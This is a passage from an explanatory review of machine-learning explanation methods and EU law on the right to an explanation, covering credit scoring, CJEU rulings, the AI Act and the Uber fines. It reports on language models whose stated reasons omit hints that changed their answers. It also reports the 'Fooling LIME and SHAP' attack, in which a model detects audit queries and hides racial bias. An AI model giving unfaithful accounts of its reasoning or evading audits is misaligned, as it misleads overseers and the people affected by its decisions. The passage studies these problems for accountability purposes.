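Ribeiro and colleagues applied Anchors to a model made of 400 decision trees, trained on data from the American lending website Lending Club. For one applicant, a FICO score (a credit score) of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For another, with a score between 649 and 699, the anchor also included the size of the loan. In a model that predicted rearrest, one anchor included being male and black, which Ribeiro and colleagues took as a sign that the model would be unfair if used for bail.

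Freiesleben and colleagues connect three of these methods to expectations that most people already have. A counterfactual can conflict with the belief that very similar people should get the same decision. A LIME explanation can conflict with the belief that a higher income should never hurt an applicant, and an anchor can conflict with a belief about which facts justify a refusal. The researchers argue that such a conflict reveals an error somewhere near the applicant's case but not necessarily in it, so it may not be enough to overturn her refusal.

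### Saliency maps: which pixels matter

A photograph with a thousand rows and a thousand columns has a million pixels, and nobody wants a million Shapley values. A saliency map displays the influence of each pixel as brightness. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it from the slope of the score for one label, say "dog", with respect to every pixel. For the pixel in row i and column j, the brightness is

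Mᵢⱼ = max over colours |∂S/∂I|

S is the score for the label and I is the value of that pixel in one of the three colours. A bright spot marks a pixel where a tiny change would alter the score a lot. A single backward calculation through the network, of the kind engineers use to train it, produces all the slopes at once. This makes the map very quick to produce, but it requires access to the network's internals. An investigator without that access can still use LIME on patches of the image. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard.

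In the loan formula, the slopes of z are 0.06 and −0.8 for every applicant. They show how sensitive the score is to each input, but not whether this applicant's income was high or low. In a neural network, the slopes differ from image to image and can be informative. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to find objects in photographs, although the network had been trained without object locations. Their method's five best guesses missed the true location for 46.4% of the images, compared with 29.9% for the winner of that year's competition, which had been trained on marked locations.

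A map shows where the influential pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin reproduces maps of a husky for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. She also describes a network for reading X-rays that picked up the word "portable" on the images, which identified the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's body. A bright spot over that word would have alerted any radiologist, but one over a lung is harder to interpret because it could mean a tumour, a tube or the edge of a rib.

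### Reasons in sentences

A lender could also give the whole application to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The output might be: "The income is modest and the applicant recently missed a payment, so the loan should be refused." This explanation is much easier to read than a list of weights, and the applicant could ask follow-up questions.

A language model produces text in small pieces, computing each piece from all the text before it. Its reasons can therefore influence the decision if it writes them first, but not if the lender asks for them afterwards. The applicant who receives the letter can't tell which happened. She may not get the full text either, because some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning.

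Neither procedure compares the written reasons with the calculations inside the model. By contrast, Shapley values must add up to the difference in scores, anyone with access can submit a counterfactual application to see if it succeeds, and an anchor has a measured precision. Researchers need separate experiments to learn whether written reasons describe what the model did. A lender can run a simple one by deleting the missed payment from the file and asking the model again, preferably several times, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If the decision never changes, the missed payment was probably not decisive, even if it was prominent in the letter.

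Lenders can also use language models only to put the results of another method into words. Sovrano and colleagues make a similar distinction between methods that extract information from a model and methods that present it to people. Given the Shapley values of −0.6 for income and −0.4 for the missed payment, a language model could write: "Your income and your missed payment both lowered your score, and your income lowered it slightly more." Anyone with the two numbers can check that sentence, but no such check is possible when the language model both made the decision and wrote the reasons.

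## Do explanations describe what the model really did?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model did. In the loan example, the lender could truthfully give either of two main reasons for refusing the same applicant: her income, if it compared her with the average applicant, or her missed payment, if it compared her with a customer who earned somewhat more and had no missed payments.

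Both explanations are faithful, since anyone with the formula can check the sums. But they answer different questions, and an applicant whose letter names only "the main reason" can't tell which question the lender chose. Nobody can check an opaque model's sums this way, so researchers have had to find indirect tests. An explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process, as Sun notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), so researchers can't rely on how convincing it sounds.

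### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They didn't mind different numbers, because the methods use different scales, but they expected the methods to rank the same inputs highest, in the same order and with the same sign. One recalled a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against the refusal.

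The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. They ranked the inputs by importance under each method and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs to rank, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where every word is an input. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP nearly agreed (0.90) when both ranked patches of the image, but two gradient-based methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

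Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Much of this conflict is less alarming than it sounds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline and treat missing inputs the same way. A plain saliency map and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities, so they need not match. By this standard, the lender's two explanations don't disagree. That helps a data scientist, who can look up the baseline, but not an applicant who receives only a one-sentence explanation.

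Explanation methods sometimes disagree for more fundamental reasons. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that they can disagree when inputs vary together, even if those inputs don't interact in the model, because some methods change their assumptions about one input when they fix the other and some don't. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, including a form of faithfulness. Methods that agree can still all be wrong, according to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images.

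### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

Another way to test an explanation method is to break the model on purpose. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They redrew the saliency maps after each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal as the network loses that learning.

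In a second test they trained the network on images whose labels had been shuffled. The network could only memorise which label went with which image, so it got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Here too, a faithful map should differ from the map for a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain slope map described earlier passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Two other methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. A map of a bird could therefore look convincing simply because it outlined the bird. With two more methods, the bird stayed recognisable in the maps, but the signs of the values soon bore no relation to the original ones.

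*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later qualified these results. It found that every tested method that leaves the slopes unmodified responded to random weights, but that the outcome also depends on the method of randomisation. The test has since become a standard check on new designs, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier meant to be easier to interpret.

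Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. Explanations for tabular data can have the same problem as those for images. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy and then trained it again on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart.

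### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could build a model that looks harmless when someone explains it. LIME and SHAP query the model about invented cases, and many of these look unlike any real person. A model can therefore recognise an inspection, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised an emissions test. The researchers' models had three parts:

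1. A biased rule. For the COMPAS data, it labelled every black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk.
2. A harmless rule, which for the COMPAS data used a made-up input unrelated to race.
3. A detector, trained to tell real records from invented ones. It applied the biased rule to the real records and the harmless rule to the rest.

The table gives the results for models with a single harmless input.

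| Data | Biased rule uses | LIME ranks the harmless input first | SHAP no longer ranks the protected input first | Same decisions as the biased rule (version built for SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in American communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. The models built to deceive LIME made the same decision as the biased rule in every real case. Those built to deceive SHAP departed from the biased rule in 9% to 25% of cases, because the detector misclassified some real people as invented ones. When the harmless rule used two inputs instead of one, the attack kept race from ranking first in SHAP's explanations for only 67% of the COMPAS defendants. Shapley values must add up to the whole difference in scores, which tends to spread the shares over several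 inputs.

These models were also extreme, putting every black defendant in the high-risk group. Anyone who counted their outcomes by race, as ProPublica did for COMPAS, would have noticed this at once. The experiment shows that a clean explanation isn't evidence of a fair model, but it doesn't show that such a model could pass an ordinary audit. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

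### An explanation that leaves out race

A company that can choose the explanation can mislead people without tampering with its model. Suppose a model uses only input A, and input B always has the same value as A. A rule that uses B in place of A will make identical predictions, but it will be wrong about which input the model uses.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading explanations could lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students unanimously rejected race and gender, and most favoured earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates, and wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated it. They showed 41 of the students either the model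 or one of the imitations and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

Only 9.1% of the students who saw the real model trusted it, as did 10% of those who saw an imitation that mentioned race and gender. Trust rose to 70% with an imitation that left out race, gender and both favourites, and to 88% with one that replaced race and gender with the favourites, even though that last imitation agreed with the model in 98.2% of cases. Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The other six students could ask how the model treated particular groups, and only one of them trusted it.

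An imitation can also make a model look worse than it is. Rudin criticises ProPublica for fitting a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluding that COMPAS itself depended on race. COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other facts correlated with race. This criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's error rates, which the reporters counted directly.

### Who chooses the explanation?

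Bordt and colleagues think the answer to this question decides whether a post-hoc explanation is worth having. In a cooperative setting, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, everyone wants the most revealing explanation. A refused loan is their standard example of an adversarial setting. The bank would rather give an explanation that nobody can contest, and it can do so without lying because it chooses the method, settings, comparison group and model.

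The bank can therefore choose from many explanations. In a well-known set of German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear formula and an opaque model agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations for the same prediction could be quite different. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also finds that models with matching predictions can have different SHAP values. Such explanations may all be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways, but the bank still chooses which model to use and therefore which explanation applies.

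Bordt and colleagues conclude that in adversarial settings these explanations are pointless or even harmful. An examiner has to query the model to check whether an explanation fits it, and if she can do that, she might as well test the model for discrimination directly. This argument is convincing for an examiner but less so for the applicant, who cannot query the model. If the applicant's letter listed both contributions instead of one main reason, she would see the missed payment whichever comparison the lender used, and could check whether it was a clerical error. A regulator could also prescribe one method and one comparison group for all lenders, which would still be a rather arbitrary choice but would prevent lenders from choosing case by case.

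Sovrano and colleagues ranked ten methods against the explanation duties in the EU's AI Act, which offers a possible starting point for choosing one. They gave each method 1 to 5 points for properties such as faithfulness, stability and resistance to manipulation, and weighted the properties by what each article requires. For Article 86, which covers explanations for people affected by a decision, SHAP came first with 0.80. Anchors scored 0.68 and RuleSHAP, which uses Shapley values to build rules, scored 0.67. SHAP also came first for the articles on technical documentation and on information for deployers.

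SHAP's score of 0.80 is the average of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. The robustness score includes 4 points out of 5 for resisting manipulation, which looks generous given the experiments by Slack and colleagues. If SHAP got 1 point for this, as LIME did, its average would drop to 0.73, still the highest. But its full marks for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values, and Sovrano and colleagues accept that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful. If SHAP also got only 4 points for faithfulness, its average would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

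So the ranking depends on a few debatable points. ChatGPT drafted the scores and the researchers changed every one. They say the totals do not prove compliance. None of the properties covers the choice of comparison group, even though that choice alone changed the main reason in the applicant's explanation.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The ranking leaves out interpretable models that make the decision themselves, which Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Her central argument is that a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the opaque model perfectly, it would be a copy, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person reading it can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

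The argument works well against explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's local formula or the rules in the bail study, but it is weaker against counterfactuals. A statement like "You would have got the loan with an income of €46,700" can be exactly true of a model with billions of weights, because it makes no claim about the rest of the model.

Rudin also has practical objections. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each of the 130-odd factors in COMPAS, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). The score ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this and so don't allow for it. Engineers who add an explanatory model to an opaque one also have to debug both.

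For data in tables, Rudin disputes the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate. She cites her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, which used records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it found and corrected mistakes in the data, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

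That is one project, described by a participant. The comparisons in the previous section gave mixed results, but they used fixed data, so they would miss the improvement Rudin describes, which came from changing the data. Even so, nobody can promise a lender that it will lose nothing by using an interpretable model. A weaker version of her claim holds up better: a lender that has never tried to build an interpretable model has no basis for saying it needs an opaque one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) complains that most people don't even try, and would allow opaque models for high-stakes decisions only when "absolutely necessary".

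Rudin concedes that the market works against her, because no company can charge for each use of a three-line rule that anyone could apply for free. She thinks only policy can change this. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict.

Leonelli agrees with Rudin's criticism but thinks her remedy can no longer be used in many places, because a decision tree cannot do what a language model does. Leonelli would have the language model only extract facts from documents and leave the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that experts draw up in advance and outsiders can inspect. Leonelli admits that translating free text reliably into the network's fixed categories is still an unsolved problem. A lender with incomes and missed payments already in a table doesn't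 have this problem and can still choose the kind of model Rudin recommends.

### Do language models state their real reasons?

A language model that makes a decision can also write the reasons for it, but researchers cannot check those reasons against a formula. Many therefore test whether the model reports an influence they have added. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

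In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

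In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the working text that the models produced before answering acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. This is the most worrying result for a refusal letter, because the answer is the part a customer would normally see. These rates are also hard to measure precisely. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

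Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests of this kind will find less and less as models improve and stop falling for hints. They asked instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is

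gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, business and moral dilemmas. Each model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, so they seem to contain some information that other models lack.

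But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. In the income cases, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race or sex. To Mayne and colleagues, this suggests more that the models have difficulty describing how they use the most relevant facts than that they cover up social bias.

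This result is better than the hints suggested, but even the most helpful explanations left almost two thirds of the predictors' errors uncorrected. Like all such measures, this one is also indirect. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no gold standard exists, because nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning well enough to compare the text with it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a single run proves little, because both the answers and the reasons can vary from run to run.

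Someone who wants to contest a decision most needs faithful reasons when the decision is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that the usual metrics fail to detect unfaithful reasoning in those cases. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that less faithful answers tend to be more uncertain, so uncertainty might serve as a warning sign, but it finds no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness. A lender would also have little published evidence for comparing the faithfulness of language models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness tests but measure different things, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

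## Does the law give people a right to an explanation?

A lender that can choose among several true explanations has little reason to pick the one that would help an applicant most, so legal disclosure requirements matter. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

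The right has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to access their own data and get a copy from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use it. If the controller makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also requires it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information even if nobody asks for it.

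None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, lists one among its safeguards, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create rights of their own.

### The dispute of 2017

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, separated an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of why it reached a particular decision. They thought the GDPR guaranteed only the general kind. The European Parliament had wanted the binding text to require an explanation, but the final version mentioned one only in a recital. Also, Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains someone's data, usually before it has made a decision that it could explain. Since Article 15 uses the same words, Wachter and her colleagues read it the same way.

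Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it. At a minimum, it must let that person use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated, because a complete description of a system, combined with a person's data, determines the result for that person.

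This is plainly right for the lender's formula, but a complete description of a large neural network would not help an applicant. The practical question was therefore how much work a company has to do to make its model understandable to her, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not answer it until 2025.

### When a score is already the decision

Before that, the CJEU considered a case in which two companies split a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to grant or refuse loans. After a bank refused her a loan, an applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. An administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covers such scores, according to Noguera's introductory note to the case.

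On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, because only the bank would have a duty to explain the score, and it would not understand how the agency had calculated it. The ruling did not settle how much the agency has to tell them, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out.

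### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case from Vienna, the explanation didn't match the decision. A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating very good credit, although the phone company had acted on the opposite result.

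Getting an answer took years. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, then declined to do so on the ground that the agency had already said enough, although it had added nothing since losing. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included:

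- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to hand over other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had used that formula.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU compared the language versions of Article 15. Some require the information to be useful or relevant, and others require it to be significant. The court held that these meanings complement each other. More importantly, it considered the purpose of the information, which is to let people contest decisions effectively. They can't do that without understanding the reasons for a decision, so the court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to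 an explanation", as Selbst and Powles had argued. The explanation must cover both how the mechanism works and the result.

The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the model does not excuse the company from explaining. For a profile like CK's, the CJEU suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

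For the applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed one payment, the lender could write that it used her income and payment record, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned about €46,700 or had not missed the payment. A letter that mentioned only her income would be risky, because it would not show her that the missed payment had counted.

The CJEU gave priority to CK's ability to understand the explanation over her ability to check it. She is entitled to an explanation she can follow, but the court didn't adopt the expert's list, which would have let her repeat the calculation herself. She can verify her own data through the ordinary right of access, but she may need someone else to check whether the explanation matches the model.

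### Trade secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance.

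The procedure can help settle a dispute about whether an explanation is faithful, because an expert working for a judge can examine the formula and compare it with other people's scores. CK could not do that from a letter. But the procedure only helps people who complain and persist, and an authority without technical staff would have to trust much of what the company says.

### What happened next in Austria

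The CJEU interprets European law, and the national court decides the case, as the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the finance industry's trade body about it.

On 28 May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied it to another customer of a credit agency, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The agency had sent this customer three pages in 2018 and denied making any automated decisions. The customer complained in December of that year. The case revealed that the agency had given companies two scores for the customer, both indicating "very good creditworthiness". The court rejected the agency's claim of trade secrecy because, despite repeated requests, the agency had neither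 specified what was secret nor submitted the material for review. It ordered the agency to explain its procedure within four weeks or face enforcement.

In September, the privacy group noyb (2025) published an official decision about a company that had broken both of its duties to inform. The company had not told a person about an automated decision on its own initiative, and it had not explained the logic when the person asked in January 2024.

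Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since narrowed the right. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a customer's credit score. A lower court ruled that the credit agency had to give an explanation, because such a company could automatically refuse to let people pay by invoice or in instalments if their score was poor. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. It held that the mere possibility of an automated decision was not enough, and that the lower court had not established whether the retailer had actually made one about this customer or what effect it had.

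This is a defensible reading of Article 22, which concerns decisions rather than scores alone, but it makes the customer's case hard to prove. The evidence is split between the agency, which knows how it calculated the score, and the retailer, which knows how it used the score. If a website doesn't offer payment by invoice, the customer may have no refusal to cite. The customer who won in May 2025, with two very good scores, might have found it harder to win under this test.

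### A second right, in the AI Act

The GDPR's right is limited to solely automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. If a bank employee considers the score before refusing a loan, Article 22 may not apply. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right for such cases, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text.

The person asking must be subject to a decision that a deployer based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes systems for education, hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Article 86 excludes the annex's critical infrastructure category, which covers areas such as electricity and road traffic. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights.

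The deployer then owes them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies even when a human is involved. But Recital 171, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so a deployer could still argue that its staff relied mostly on something else.

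The right in Article 86 does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes an exception. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a person who receives a fully automated refusal will usually have to rely on the GDPR, so Article 86 will mostly apply to decisions in which a human took part.

Many automated decisions fall outside both. Annex III does not include automated cars. Most medical software is high-risk under a different annex, which covers regulated products, and Article 86 does not refer to that annex. Annex III does include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, so a patient whom a hospital wrongly sent to the back of the queue might have a claim to an explanation, while a patient with a misread scan has none.

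### Has Article 86 started to apply?

The AI Act comes into effect in stages. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still has the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which remains in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

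People have formally had this right since August, but they may not be able to use it yet. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, and the EU has postponed Article 6, the provision that makes a system high-risk. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The person asking for an explanation could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted to delay the right.

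The deployer has a stronger argument in Article 111. If a high-risk system came onto the market before the starting date of Chapter III, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Under the new timetable, this exempts almost every Annex III system in use today. The section of Chapter III on the bodies that certify systems has applied since August 2025, so the relevant date is open to some dispute. A bank that doesn't redesign its old scoring model might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

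Enforcement also looks weak. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of certain duties, but not for breaches of Article 86. The 2026 regulation added another duty to that list and still left out Article 86. Member states must nevertheless lay down penalties for any infringement. *The Right to Explanation*, a July 2025 article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation* (not Vredenburgh's paper of the same title), criticises Article 86 for structural weaknesses in enforceability and accountability. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) welcomed the right but expressed reservations about its practical impact.

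### The deployer may not have the answer

Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, because that is the organisation the person has dealt with. But an employer that leases a hiring tool may know little more about it than the candidates do. Other articles of the AI Act are meant to address this. Developers must supply instructions that enable deployers to interpret the output, systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers must also tell people when they use such a system on them.

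All these duties are in the postponed sections. Until December 2027, a deployer that accepted its duty under Article 86 could not use the Act to get the information it needs from its supplier, and the people affected might not know there was anything to ask about. Even after that date, the logs may no longer exist if someone waits seven months to ask.

A deployer can write access to information into its contract with the developer. It can also save the inputs and model version for each decision, so that it can later test what would have changed the result. Only the deployer can describe the human part of the decision, such as whether the employee read anything besides the score. Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses written for the Austrian social affairs ministry, covers how to answer Article 86 requests.

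### Would a technical explanation satisfy these laws?

Several legal scholars doubt that a company could meet its duties by buying software that attaches SHAP values to every refusal. In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that the requirements differ by area and that current methods do not fully satisfy those of any area, especially on the correctness of explanations and how well they indicate their own uncertainty. In 2026, Górski and, separately, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber raised further doubts about whether technical explanations satisfy the law.

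Under the GDPR, the company must explain what it "actually applied", so its explanation must match how the decision was made. LIME's weights are only approximate, and a language model's stated reasons often leave out something that changed its answer, so a company that gives a customer either one cannot be confident that the explanation is true.

Sovrano and colleagues ranked SHAP first for Article 86, but no attribution method can show what role the system had in the decision-making procedure. Suppose a bank's staff overrule the model in one case out of a thousand. An applicant would learn more about the model's role from that rate than from a list of contributions, and the rate isn't in the model.

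Counterfactual explanations have the best claim to legal backing, because the CJEU came close to recommending them and because anyone with access to the system can test whether one is true. But a lender can pick the ones that suit it, since the judgment doesn't specify how many to give or how to choose them. A rule on this point would be useful, and the Dutch data protection authority plans more guidance on the right to explanation, according to the law firm CMS.

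### The Uber decisions

Uber received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. Its software blocked drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers rated them poorly, which stopped them from earning through the platform. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European office is in Amsterdam.

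In April 2023, in a case brought by drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain several decisions to deactivate their accounts. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court thought the staff's role was little more than symbolic. It also did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the main factors behind the decisions. Later that year a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

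The Dutch authority has fined Uber three times under the GDPR. The first fine, €10 million in December 2023, was partly about access to data. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of penalties, records that Uber put the request form in an awkward place in its app and answered drivers in ways they could not understand. About 120,000 drivers then worked for Uber in Europe. The second fine, €290 million in July 2024, was for transfers of data to the United States.

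The third, of €824,990,000, concerned the deactivations themselves. In its statement on the case, *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber had suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Ravia and Hammer write in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (2026) that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has since stopped it. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to TNW's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

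Uber is appealing. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds, so it is little help in estimating how many drivers the software suspended in total.

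The case shows that regulators can make automated decisions very expensive. It is weaker evidence for the right to an explanation, because the central finding was that Uber should not have left these decisions to software. The drivers also waited six years, and the fine does not compensate them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them try to get their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

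### Outside the EU

Other countries have adopted rules that look similar at first sight but promise the individual rather different things.

| Law | Applies from | Decisions covered | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
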